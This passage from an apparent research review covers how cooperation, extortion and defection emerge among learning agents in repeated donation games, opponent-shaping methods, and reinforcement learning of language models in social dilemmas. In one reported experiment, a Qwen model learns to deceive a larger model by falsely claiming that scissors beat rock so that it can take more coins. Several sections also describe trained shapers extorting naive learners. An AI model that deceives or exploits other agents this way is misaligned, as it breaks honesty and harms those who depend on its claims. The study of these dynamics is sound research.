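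Suppose the population contains only TFT players and pure defectors. The theorem guarantees TFT if TFT players make up more than about a third of the population. It guarantees ALLD only if TFT players make up less than about one in 125,000, because two TFT players can influence each other so strongly. For proportions in between, the theorem doesn't settle the outcome.

The theorem also proves more about defection than about cooperation. The half that leads to TFT requires everyone's forgiveness to stay at the minimum, but in the full model agents would start to forgive before reaching TFT. Neither simulated population met either of the theorem's conditions when it first became unforgiving. By step 1,900 the population with equal rates met the condition for ALLD, so its collapse was then certain. The population with varied rates began to forgive before it met the condition for TFT, so the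 evidence that it reaches cooperation comes from simulation.

In that simulation, agents near TFT become more forgiving while most defectors are still defecting. In the gradient for a TFT player's forgiveness, the upward push from one other TFT player outweighs the downward push from about 125 defectors, so TFT players gain by forgiving more even if they are just 1% of the population. For a pure defector, one TFT player's push is about as strong as one defector's, so it gains by becoming more forgiving only once roughly half the population plays TFT.

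By step 4,500, many agents with different learning rates had adopted strategies close to tit-for-tat. Over the next few hundred steps, faster learners moved towards more generous strategies, and slower ones followed. By step 5,800, every agent almost always cooperated after its partner cooperated, and on average agents also cooperated after 41% of defections.

### How secure is the cooperative outcome?

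Wolfe and Plotkin's second theorem shows when such a population can stop changing. When every agent has the maximum $p$ and only forgiveness can vary, the incentive to change forgiveness disappears for all of them only if they all have $q=1-c/b-0.001$, which is 0.499 here. In a mixed population, less forgiving agents respond more strongly to reciprocal partners than more forgiving agents do, so the incentive can't be zero for every agent at once.

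At that value, each agent's $r$ equals $c/b$, and its partners earn the same whatever they do. That value is almost exactly $1-c/b$, the limit beyond which GTFT no longer resists defectors. The learners become as forgiving as they can without making defection profitable, so they have little margin for error.

As the average forgiveness approached one half in the main simulation, several agents began to exploit the others. Most of the population became slightly less forgiving in response, and all but one of the exploiters went back to returning cooperation. When the simulation ended at step 25,000, the remaining exploiter was still cooperating after only 68% of its partners' cooperative moves. Wolfe and Plotkin then followed a sample of 125 agents for ten billion further updates, at learning rates a hundred times as high. The exploiter moved almost all the way to GTFT, which suggests the population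 converges very slowly.

A tiny disturbance can destroy cooperation if all agents are identical and learn at the same rate. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that, if the learning steps aren't too large, such a population can never return to GTFT once its $r$ is below $c/b$. Every agent then faces copies of itself that aren't reciprocal enough, so each one lowers both $p$ and $q$. In one simulation, they raised every agent's forgiveness by a millionth, and the agents with equal rates ended up defecting. A population with varied rates also left GTFT but eventually returned. A policy that trains only against its own copy resembles the identical population, since it has no slower learners to give it an incentive to cooperate.

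They also tried less uniform disturbances, in 500 simulations for each condition. Each simulation began with 250 agents at GTFT, and the program moved a random fraction of them a short distance in random directions. Every agent in every population returned to the maximum $p$ when the rates varied, but none did when the rates were equal. The proof doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that all agents move to the same new strategy, but the simulations leave little doubt about the difference for this game.

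Variation produces cooperation in only some donation games. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 25 populations at each combination of population size, benefit-to-cost ratio and amount of variation. Cooperation was more common at higher ratios. More variation allowed it to emerge at somewhat lower ratios, but at some ratios no amount of variation was enough. With ten agents, populations with the same settings had different results. With 1,000, a sharp boundary separated the settings where nearly all populations cooperated from those where nearly all defected, because the random starting mix of strategies varies less between large populations.

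### Why equal learners cooperate in one study and defect in the other

All the agents in McAvoy and colleagues' simulations learned at the same rate, yet they cooperated. With equal rates, Wolfe and Plotkin's agents defected. The closest comparison is between that result and the runs in which McAvoy and colleagues also used reactive strategies:

| | McAvoy and colleagues | Wolfe and Plotkin, equal rates |
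|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 3, 0, 5 and 1 | Donation game, $b=1$, $c=0.5$ |
| Partner's $r$ needed near mutual defection | Above 1/4 | Above 1/2 |
| Starting strategies | Arcsine | Uniform |
| Agent learns from | One random partner at a time | The average over everyone |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Outcome | Cooperation | Defection |

One possible explanation is that random encounters act as noise. An agent that learns from one partner at a time is pushed differently at each step, which could keep some agents reciprocal by luck. When Wolfe and Plotkin added noise by making small random changes to every update, populations with equal rates also reached strategies close to GTFT.

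Noise can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation also emerges from the infinite-population equation that McAvoy and colleagues derived. That equation uses only the average push on each strategy, so luck in individual encounters has no effect. Solving it on a computer requires a grid that blurs the strategies slightly, which might act like a little noise. But Wolfe and Plotkin solved an infinite-population version of their own model on a similar grid, and with equal rates it still ended in defection.

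Noise also isn't enough without a population. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 1,000 isolated pairs of noisy learners, and 98.9% of them fell below 5% cooperation. The other 1.1% stayed near full cooperation. With strategies chosen uniformly, both members of a pair start with $r$ above one half about 1.6% of the time, so most of the cooperating pairs may have started that way by chance.

The larger strategy space can't explain the difference either. In the main simulations by McAvoy and colleagues, agents could respond to both players' last moves, but they also cooperated when limited to the reactive strategies used in Wolfe and Plotkin's model.

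The starting distribution could matter more. An arcsine start produces about four times as many agents with $p$ above 0.9 and $q$ below 0.1 as a uniform start, and about forty times as many with $p$ above 0.99 and $q$ below 0.01. These are the agents that must survive the initial collapse. McAvoy and colleagues got cooperation from a uniform start, but they report that result for the larger strategy space, not for reactive strategies.

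The payoffs also differ, in a way that favours the same outcome. With a threshold of one quarter, 28% of uniformly chosen strategies are reciprocal enough to reward cooperation near mutual defection, compared with only 12.5% at a threshold of one half. Wolfe and Plotkin found that populations whose learning rates vary little can cooperate if the ratio of benefit to cost is high enough. Payoffs therefore seem the most likely explanation, especially since starting from uniformly chosen strategies didn't prevent cooperation in McAvoy and colleagues' larger strategy space.

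A smaller difference concerns agents already at minimum forgiveness. In McAvoy and colleagues' model, meeting a defector can't lower such an agent's forgiveness any further, but meeting a reciprocal partner can raise it. Wolfe and Plotkin average the effects of all partners before updating an agent, so a majority of defectors can completely cancel the increase. This difference could help McAvoy and colleagues' agents begin forgiving, although their steps are so small that frequent meetings with defectors would soon return them to the minimum.

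The two results are therefore compatible, but neither study isolates the cause of the difference. A direct test would give Wolfe and Plotkin's equal-rate learners the payoffs that McAvoy and colleagues used, then vary the starting distribution and the step size separately. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the earlier result to brief, random encounters, but say that the effect of sampling opponents in their own model is unknown.

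### Other games and small neural networks

Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, extended the comparison between fixed and random partners to games where the situation can change from round to round. They used populations of 50 agents that could respond to both players' last moves, and averaged each result over ten runs.

One game is a version of Coins with no board, only the choice of whether to take a coin. In another, a player can help its partner a little or a lot, but the larger favour lowers the helper's own reward so much more that the smaller one is better for the pair. A third is a prisoner's dilemma in which repeated mutual defection damages the environment, after which every choice gives a negative reward.

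Agents earned higher average rewards with random partners than with fixed partners in all three games and in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the game with two sizes of favour, populations with random partners settled on the smaller, more efficient one, so they weren't just learning to help as much as possible. In the game with a damaged environment, agents with random partners cooperated fully, while fixed pairs cooperated about two thirds of the time and earned slightly more than −1, compared with −5 for constant defection.

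These simulations used exact gradients, which an agent can calculate only if it knows the rules of the game and its partner's strategy. Merrill and McAvoy repeated them with agents that estimated the gradient from 250 rounds of play. Learning took longer, but agents with random partners still did better in every game.

When Merrill and McAvoy varied the population size from 2 to 50 agents in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation began to emerge consistently at about ten agents and became more reliable above that. Larger populations took no longer to start cooperating. But Wolfe and Plotkin's outcomes were still mixed at ten agents, so the number needed probably depends on the payoffs and starting strategies.

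Merrill and McAvoy cite earlier studies in which agents with random partners learned to defect. In one, the agents used Q-learning and played a single round with each partner. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that the learning method, the single rounds or too little training may explain the difference. Single rounds alone would be enough to explain it, because a partner who never gets another move can't return cooperation.

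Merrill and McAvoy credit the recovery to forgiving agents, who continue to cooperate after a defection and so let defectors return to cooperation. Their evidence is a visualisation of how strategies change during training, and they don't report what happens if forgiving agents are removed. The gradient for reactive strategies suggests instead that reciprocal agents first make cooperation profitable, and forgiveness then helps them recover from defections. An agent who forgives everything has $r=0$ and gives its partners a reason to defect. Agents that remember both players' moves have more ways to combine reciprocity with forgiveness, so forgiveness could matter more in Merrill and McAvoy's populations.

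The distribution of starting strategies mattered more for neural networks than for strategies stored as a table of probabilities. Merrill and McAvoy used networks with one small hidden layer and first trained each to reproduce a randomly chosen strategy. Populations of 50 networks reliably learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when those strategies came from the arcsine distribution, but often failed to when they came from the uniform distribution. Populations that used tables cooperated from both starting distributions, although they did worse when the starting probabilities were even more extreme than in the arcsine distribution.

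Merrill and McAvoy attribute this to networks sharing weights between situations. They compared 2,000 random networks and found little relation between how far apart two networks' weights were and how differently the networks performed. A few updates might therefore wipe out the differences in behaviour that a population needs. They propose adjusting each update to account for how the weights affect behaviour, which would make a network learn more like a table.

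In another experiment, a separate network learned to compress each strategy, stored as a table, into a few numbers, and agents then learned by changing those numbers instead of the full table. Populations with random partners reached cooperation much faster, while fixed pairs still tended to defect.

The network experiments used exact gradients and a one-state game with a memory of one round, a far simpler setting than the original Coins game or the orchard. None of the three studies tested whether varied learning rates would help neural networks cooperate, or whether changing partners would work with large networks that see images or long histories. Merrill and McAvoy also leave language models to future work. Agents that start as copies of one trained model would be a particularly hard case, because selfish learners with fixed rates depend on reciprocal strategies already present in the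 population.

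## Does learning to influence other learners produce cooperation?

Naive learners ignore how their behaviour changes what their partners learn. An agent that uses opponent shaping (a shaper) accounts for how other agents learn and acts so that they learn behaviour that benefits it. Two shapers can lead each other to cooperate, but a shaper can also teach a naive partner to accept a very low payoff.

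### Including the other agent's next update

An early method, known as LOLA, comes from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be agent 1's payoff when the two agents have parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and $V_2$ agent 2's payoff. A naive learner follows the gradient $\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1$. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take one naive step of size $\eta$, which changes $\theta_2$ by $\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, and it tries to maximise its payoff after that step. To a first approximation, it then follows

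$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1\;+\;\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\bigr)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2 .$$

The extra term multiplies how much agent 1 gains when its opponent changes, $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$, by how agent 1's parameters alter the direction in which its opponent learns, $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$.

In a single round of the donation game, the extra term is zero. An agent loses $c$ by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither can change what the other learns, and LOLA agents defect like naive ones. Repetition changes this. Suppose that the opponent cooperates in a share $y$ of rounds regardless of what has happened, and the LOLA agent plays a reactive strategy. The opponent's gradient is $br-c$, so the LOLA agent can influence its learning through $r$. With $b=3$, $c=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and $p$, $q$ and $y$ all at one half, the LOLA agent's strategy changes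 at these rates:

| | Naive gradient | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating after cooperation ($p$) | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Cooperating after defection ($q$) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

A naive learner would lower $p$ and $q$ equally, leaving $r$ at zero. The LOLA agent instead returns cooperation more often and forgives defection less often. Once its $r$ exceeds one third, the opponent learns to cooperate.

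But when the opponent cooperates in most rounds, reciprocating lowers the LOLA agent's payoff by more than further influence raises it, so the agent lowers $p$ again. The pair settles with the opponent cooperating in 80% of rounds and the LOLA agent reciprocating a third of that cooperation. The LOLA agent earns 2.13 per round, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and its opponent earns 0. Two naive learners would have earned 0 each, so shaping raises the average payoff, but the LOLA agent receives the entire gain.

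Foerster and colleagues found a better outcome when both agents used LOLA and could respond to each other's last moves. In 50 training runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners learned to defect. A LOLA agent also earned more than a naive learner when the two met, so a selfish agent has a reason to switch to LOLA. Agents that tried to exploit LOLA by anticipating one step further gained nothing extra.

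This result depends on the agents storing their strategies as a table of probabilities. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that LOLA often ends in mutual defection when neural networks represent the strategies. It can fail even with tables. When they re-encoded the same five probabilities through a change of coordinates, LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. They also gave two networks different weights but identical behaviour, and a single LOLA update made them behave very differently. This sensitivity to encoding is a serious weakness if an agent has to infer its opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves, since the moves don't reveal which encoding to assume.

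As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues limit how far each update changes an agent's behaviour, instead of how far it changes the weights, and assume that the opponent learns in the same way. Agents trained with this method cooperated more reliably than LOLA agents in several games. Merrill and McAvoy proposed a related correction for networks that learn in populations.

### From extortion to cooperation

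LOLA needs explicit assumptions about how the opponent learns. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes a shaper that learns from experience instead. The shaper plays a long sequence of games against a naive learner, which updates between games. The shaper can remember the whole sequence and updates only at the end, to raise its total reward over all the games. A move that teaches the naive learner to cooperate can therefore benefit the shaper several games later.

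Meulemans and colleagues used this set-up to explain why shapers sometimes cooperate. They studied the repeated donation game with $b=2$ and $c=1$, using exact gradients and strategies based on both players' last moves. A shaper trained against naive learners learned an extortion strategy like those of Press and Dyson, even if it started as an unconditional defector.

Two shapers that had learned extortion then trained against each other, and both became cooperative. The threshold for reactive strategies may explain why. The extortioner described earlier, which returns 60% of its partner's cooperation, has $r=0.6$, well above the threshold of one third, so when two of these extortioners meet, each gains by cooperating more, starting by forgiving more often. Neither can profit from extorting the other, because the other shaper doesn't change its strategy between games the way a naive learner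 does.

Cooperation also emerged when Meulemans and colleagues trained shapers in a mixed group with naive learners. Training against naive learners moved the shapers from defection towards extortion, and training against one another moved them from extortion to cooperation. Unconditional defection by everyone was no longer an equilibrium in this group. Without the naive learners, the shapers kept defecting against one another, because they never observed another agent learning and so had no evidence that reciprocity could change a partner's behaviour. The naive learners may be needed mainly to start cooperation, since shapers that had already learned extortion went on to cooperate without them.

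Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperate when each agent simulates its opponent taking a few naive learning steps, but earn little when it simulates many. The same account explains this result. The simulated learner starts from the real opponent's strategy, which is itself extortionate. After a few steps it still resembles an extortioner, so the agent has a reason to cooperate with it. After many steps it has become a compliant naive learner, so both agents try to extort, even though neither real opponent is compliant. To check this, Meulemans and colleagues took a policy trained with 20 simulated steps and trained a new naive learner against it, and the policy did extort the new learner. Adding an ordinary gradient term, computed against the opponent's current strategy, improved the results with many steps.

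With neural networks, the shaper's credit for each move also has to reflect how the partner learns. If a naive learner updates on a batch of 100 parallel games, a move in one game has only about a hundredth of the influence on that update, but the update then affects all 100 games. Meulemans and colleagues derived a rule that accounts for both effects. Shapers trained with it in mixed groups extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another, without being told which type they faced. Networks trained with an earlier shaping method, which gave the current game too much weight, all ended up defecting.

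Another experiment used a two-player game in which apples grow faster if someone cleans a polluted river, and either player can freeze the other for a while. Shapers trained with naive learners got them to do more of the cleaning and to freeze their opponent less. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained by the other methods. When shapers trained in a mixed group played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less.

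### Learners that adapt during a game

In their experiments, Meulemans and colleagues assign some agents to be naive learners and others to be shapers. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, propose that one network can be both. A network that reads the history of a game can change its behaviour during the game without changing its weights, which is known as in-context learning. Such a network works like a naive learner within each game, because it adapts to its opponent's moves. It also works like a shaper across games, because training changes its weights to increase its payoff against adaptive opponents.

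Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to play a 100-round donation game with $b=2$ and $c=1$. Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The networks' inputs did not identify the opponent.

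Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. The first, a standard actor-critic algorithm, makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the network predicted. In the second, called predictive policy improvement, the network learns to predict moves and rewards. Before each move, it simulates 15 rounds ahead for each option and shifts its choice slightly towards the one with the better simulated result. They then retrained the network on all the games so far and repeated this process for 30 phases.

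Under both methods, the networks converged to cooperation, with results averaged over ten random seeds. Two changes to the set-up led to mutual defection instead:

- **No fixed strategies.** The networks trained only against another learning network.
- **Known opponents.** The networks still met the fixed strategies, but before each game they received the strategy's probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner.

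The comparison with known opponents is more informative than the one without fixed strategies, because removing those strategies also removes every opponent that reliably rewards cooperation, which might be enough to explain the defection. Networks that knew their opponents met just as many fixed strategies and still defected, so exposure to varied opponents isn't sufficient for cooperation. According to Weis and colleagues, cooperation depends on a network having to work out during the game who its opponent is, because this makes it adaptable enough for others to shape.

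They then tested each link of this explanation separately, mainly with the predictive method:

1. They trained a network against random fixed strategies only. When it met a particular strategy, it moved towards the best response within a single game.
2. They froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the reward by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
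3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change until both cooperated.

Networks in the full mixed set-up showed the same pattern early in training. A network tried to extort its opponent at the start of a game, and cooperation between learners increased as the game went on. When the opponent turned out to be a fixed strategy that didn't resemble tit-for-tat, the network mostly defected.

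In the third experiment, cooperation was less stable under the actor-critic method. Actor-critic extortioners had earlier earned about 1.25 per round, compared with about 0.9 under the predictive method. An extortioner that cooperated half the time with a partner that always cooperated would earn 1.5, and its partner would earn nothing. When two extortioners met, they moved towards cooperation under both methods, but some actor-critic pairs later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

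The fixed length of the games could also matter for larger networks. Defecting in the last round can't reduce future cooperation, and an agent that expects defection there has less reason to cooperate in the round before. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a network that could count the rounds might learn to behave differently.

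### Training language models on their own rewards

Language models already adapt to the history in their prompt, and their earlier training gives them some tendency to cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether that tendency survives reinforcement learning in social dilemmas. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. In the prisoner's dilemma, they gave the two actions neutral labels so that the models couldn't simply recognise the game.

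In one of these, called Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, depending on privately dealt rock, paper or scissors hands. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If the claims add up to more than ten, each player gets a proportional share. Two players who always ask for all ten coins get five each, worth 27.5 on average. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50 each.

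Piche and colleagues first trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, by ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent maximising its own reward. All of them converged to greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their average rewards started above what greedy players earn and fell during training. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. The gradient formula for a policy trained against its own copy predicts this kind of decline, and the models declined even though they started out cooperative.

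Piche and colleagues compared two alternatives. One trains each agent on the sum of both players' rewards. The other, Advantage Alignment, is a simpler form of opponent shaping that doesn't differentiate through the opponent's update, which would be impractical for a large model. The three methods differ in how strongly they reinforce the move an agent made in round $t$. Let $A_t$ be the agent's advantage, meaning how much better it did after that move than on average, and $A'_t$ its opponent's advantage from the same round. Ordinary training uses $A_t$ as the weight and summed rewards use $A_t+A'_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

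$$A_t+\beta\gamma\,A'_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts older rounds. If the agent has recently done better than average, the sum is positive and the update favours moves that help the opponent. If it has done badly, the sum is negative and the update favours moves that hurt the opponent. The formula thus encourages reciprocity, whereas summed rewards encourage helping whatever the opponent has done.

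The difference shows when the trained agents meet greedy ones. These are average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, over eight seeds:

| Training | With its own kind | Against greedy agents | Greedy agents' reward against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

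Agents trained on summed rewards have the highest average payoff when they play one another, but a greedy agent among them earns slightly more than they do. If agents copied the more successful ones, greed would spread and the average would fall to 27.5. Among agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a greedy agent earns 30.0 while the others earn 41.6, so greed wouldn't spread. The same figures imply that agents trained with Advantage Alignment would do better than greedy ones in a mixed population once they made up about 10% of it. Tit-for-tat similarly needs to make up a small share of a population of defectors before it does better than they do.

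The other dividing game, in which players see each other's values but can't send messages, gave similar results. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 109.8 with each other, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs. Against greedy agents, they earned 82.0, while agents programmed to always cooperate earned 68.3. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the extra term lowered the average reward from 2.96 (just below the maximum for mutual cooperation) to 1.0.

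Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs with Advantage Alignment failed and ended in greedy play. If those two earned what ordinary greedy agents earn, the other six averaged about 46 when playing with agents trained the same way. Piche and colleagues also report that the method partly exploits unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 while the cooperators earn 37.1. Under the same assumption, both sides would earn about 43 in the six successful runs, so the apparent exploitation might come largely from the two failed runs.

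A fixed opponent is a harder test, because a learner can search for its weaknesses. Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. They didn't train the larger model further, and they ran it with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit it. Sometimes the Qwen model claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this. When they repeated the training against a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner found no such weakness and learned to cooperate.

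In these experiments, variety among opponents helped produce cooperation but wasn't enough on its own. During training with Advantage Alignment, half the games were against earlier versions of the agent. Without these opponents, agents became greedy in the dividing game that had no messages. But when Piche and colleagues kept the earlier versions and removed the extra term from the update, agents became greedy in every game. Weis and colleagues' networks, by contrast, learned to cooperate without any special update. Earlier versions of one agent are much less varied than random strategies, and few of them may reward cooperation once the agent has become greedy, which could explain the difference. Adding random fixed strategies to the language models' training would test this explanation.

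Advantage Alignment also needs the opponent's advantages during training but not afterward, and competing companies are unlikely to share them. The method worked less well outside the Qwen family. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B with the same settings, its output became malformed in all three runs. All their games had two players, so the results don't show whether this reciprocity would work in a larger group, where punishing one defector can also hurt cooperators.

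### When only one side shapes

The studies by Weis and Piche and their colleagues look for training that makes both sides cooperate. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, paired one language-model shaper with one naive language model. Both were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and each move was a single token. The naive model updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five such episodes, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. These are the average rewards per round after training:

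| Game | Two naive learners, average | Shaper | Its naive partner | Average with a shaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 2.03 |
| Hawk-dove (chicken) | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| Matching pennies | 0.00 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both players prefer the same outcome, so the shaper's influence helps its partner as much as itself. In hawk-dove and in matching pennies, which is zero-sum, the shaper only redistributes the payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff doubles even though the partner loses nine tenths of its own. Because the average can rise while one player is severely exploited, measuring cooperation requires checking how the payoff is divided.

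The partner in the prisoner's dilemma could have secured a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting. Ordinary extortion can't push a partner below that level if the partner responds optimally, so this one must have failed to learn its best response. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the partner continued to cooperate, and then slowly lowered it further. One likely reason the partner didn't learn to defect is that a model that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it gets little evidence that defection would earn more. The result was similar for partners that began with different tendencies to cooperate.

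Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma so that it preferred mutual cooperation to every other outcome. The shaper then taught its selfish partner to cooperate in return, and the partner earned 2.86 per round instead of 1.00. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both payoffs worked less well, because it then preferred to cooperate even with a defector, and its partner had no reason to stop defecting.

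In these experiments, the researchers set the number of naive learners. If successful agents were copied, a learner earning 0.10 would soon disappear, and shapers would increasingly meet one another. The average payoff would then depend on whether the shapers had already learned to reward cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues' shapers cooperated when they had previously trained against naive learners, but defected when they had only trained with other shapers.

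## How do matching, reputation and the unit of selection change the result?

Who meets whom affects the result even for agents much simpler than shapers. In the donation game with random matching, unconditional cooperators always shrink as a share of the population when competing with defectors. If cooperators meet one another often enough, their share grows instead, and the average payoff rises too.

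### Meeting one's own type

Suppose that an agent meets its own type with probability $\alpha$ and a random member of the population the rest of the time. Biologists call this extra chance of meeting one's own type assortment. If a share $x$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability $\alpha+(1-\alpha)x$, and a defector's partner with probability $(1-\alpha)x$. Their payoffs are

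$$\pi_C=b\,[\alpha+(1-\alpha)x]-c,\qquad \pi_D=b\,(1-\alpha)x.$$

The difference is $\alpha b-c$, so cooperators gain share exactly when $\alpha b>c$, however rare or common they are. The average payoff is still $x(b-c)$, because every cooperator still pays $c$ and gives somebody $b$. Under the replicator dynamics it changes at the rate

$$(b-c)(\alpha b-c)\,x(1-x).$$

With $b=3$ and $c=1$, the threshold for $\alpha$ is one third. Suppose 10% of the population cooperates. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, cooperators earn 0.65 and defectors earn 0.15, so cooperation spreads. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, cooperators earn −0.16 and defectors earn 0.24, so cooperation declines. Assortment helps cooperation because defectors do more of their harm to other defectors, which weakens the negative covariance between a strategy's payoff and its opponents' payoffs.

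William Hamilton published the same inequality in 1964 for animals that help their relatives, with relatedness in place of $\alpha$. In Hamilton's rule, relatedness measures how much more likely a relative is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is one half for full siblings and one quarter for half-siblings, so with $b=3$ and $c=1$, selection favours helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling. The same calculation works for artificial agents, which have no family, because it depends only on the correlation between partners, whatever produces it.

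The ratio $c/b$ is also the degree of reciprocity above which cooperating raises an agent's payoff in the repeated game. In both cases, each cooperative act has to bring at least $c/b$ extra cooperative acts in return, either because the partner responds or because cooperators tend to have cooperative partners.

Assortment has different effects in other games. In the hawk-dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 cuts the share of hawks from 50% to 25% and raises the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.8, because hawks meet other hawks more often. In the stag hunt that began with 70% stag hunters, any $\alpha$ above one sixth would have sent the population to the better outcome. But when two agents earn 1 each only if they do different jobs, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 lowers the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.4, because partners more often do the same job.

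When agents copy successful strategies, a strategy can spread because of the partners it happens to meet. A naive learner responds only to the consequences of its own actions, so a policy that trains against its own copy learns to defect even though it always meets its own type. To learn to cooperate, learners need an arrangement in which cooperating brings them better partners or better treatment.

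### Choosing partners

The simplest arrangement lets agents leave their partners. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analyse learners that each have a single probability of cooperating and can't respond to a partner's moves. Under the out-for-tat rule, two players stay together only if both have just cooperated. Otherwise the learner draws a new partner at random.

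Take an episode of two rounds, and let $\mu$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of the probability of cooperating across the population. A learner that defects in the first round gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability $\mu$. A learner that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and such partners are more cooperative than average. Its partner in the second round cooperates with probability $\mu+v$. Cooperating thus gains $bv$ in better company and costs $c$ in each round, so it pays if

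$$bv>2c.$$

The variance is highest, at one quarter, when half the population always cooperates and half always defects. The benefit must then be more than eight times the cost. Russell and colleagues give a minimum of four times, but their formula implies eight.

This agrees with the rule for assortment. In the evenly divided population, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator in the first round, but cooperators are 25 percentage points more likely to do so in the second. The average $\alpha$ over the two rounds is therefore one eighth, and $\alpha b>c$ gives the same threshold. Longer episodes help cooperators because cooperative pairs stay together. Over ten rounds, the average $\alpha$ between these two types is 0.40, which is enough for unconditional cooperators to do better than defectors when $b=3$ and $c=1$.

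If all agents are equally cooperative, keeping a partner is no better than drawing a new one. Russell and colleagues prove that, on average, a sufficiently varied population becomes more cooperative under out-for-tat but does not reach full cooperation. When partners always stay or always leave, the population ends in defection. This doesn't contradict the success of changing partners at random between long games, because the agents in that setting could reciprocate within each game, unlike the agents here.

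In simulations with 1,000 agents, $b=3$ and $c=0.1$, out-for-tat produced one cluster of cooperators and another of defectors. The initial variance was 0.05, slightly below the 0.067 needed to meet the condition, so chance differences in learning probably added the remaining variance. When every agent began with a 50% chance of cooperating, a cooperative cluster formed only at higher learning rates, which spread the agents out faster.

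Agents can also learn whom to play. *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) studied 900 agents on a square grid. Each agent had one network that chose which of its four neighbours to play and another that chose between cooperating and defecting. Two neighbours played only if both agreed. Two cooperators received 1 each, a defector received $T$ from a cooperator, and every other payoff was zero.

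With $T=1.20$, 98.7% of agents ended up cooperating. They had begun to sort themselves in the first ten episodes of training, when neighbouring cooperators agreed to play 77% of the time and neighbouring defectors 45%. But at $T=1.26$, only 29.4% cooperated, even though the temptation was still small. The agents were also helped by a training signal that included the average payoff of each action across the whole population, which independent agents wouldn't know.

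In the later paper *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents on a prisoner's dilemma in which the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost. Each agent learned only from its own rewards and could choose any other agent as its partner after seeing the others' recent moves. Mutual cooperation became common whether agents saw one, five or ten past moves, but it took longer when they saw more. A longer record helped defectors tell unconditional cooperators from agents that retaliate, so they could keep choosing the unconditional cooperators as partners.

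Telling agents who their opponent was reduced cooperation more. When agents saw one past move and the opponent's identity, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of games. Son and colleagues attribute this to how much each side has to learn. A defector only has to learn how to treat the agent it has chosen, but a popular cooperator has many partners and, once it treats each one separately, must learn to retaliate against each defector separately. When agents saw five or ten past moves, they relied less on identity, and cooperation rose above 50%.

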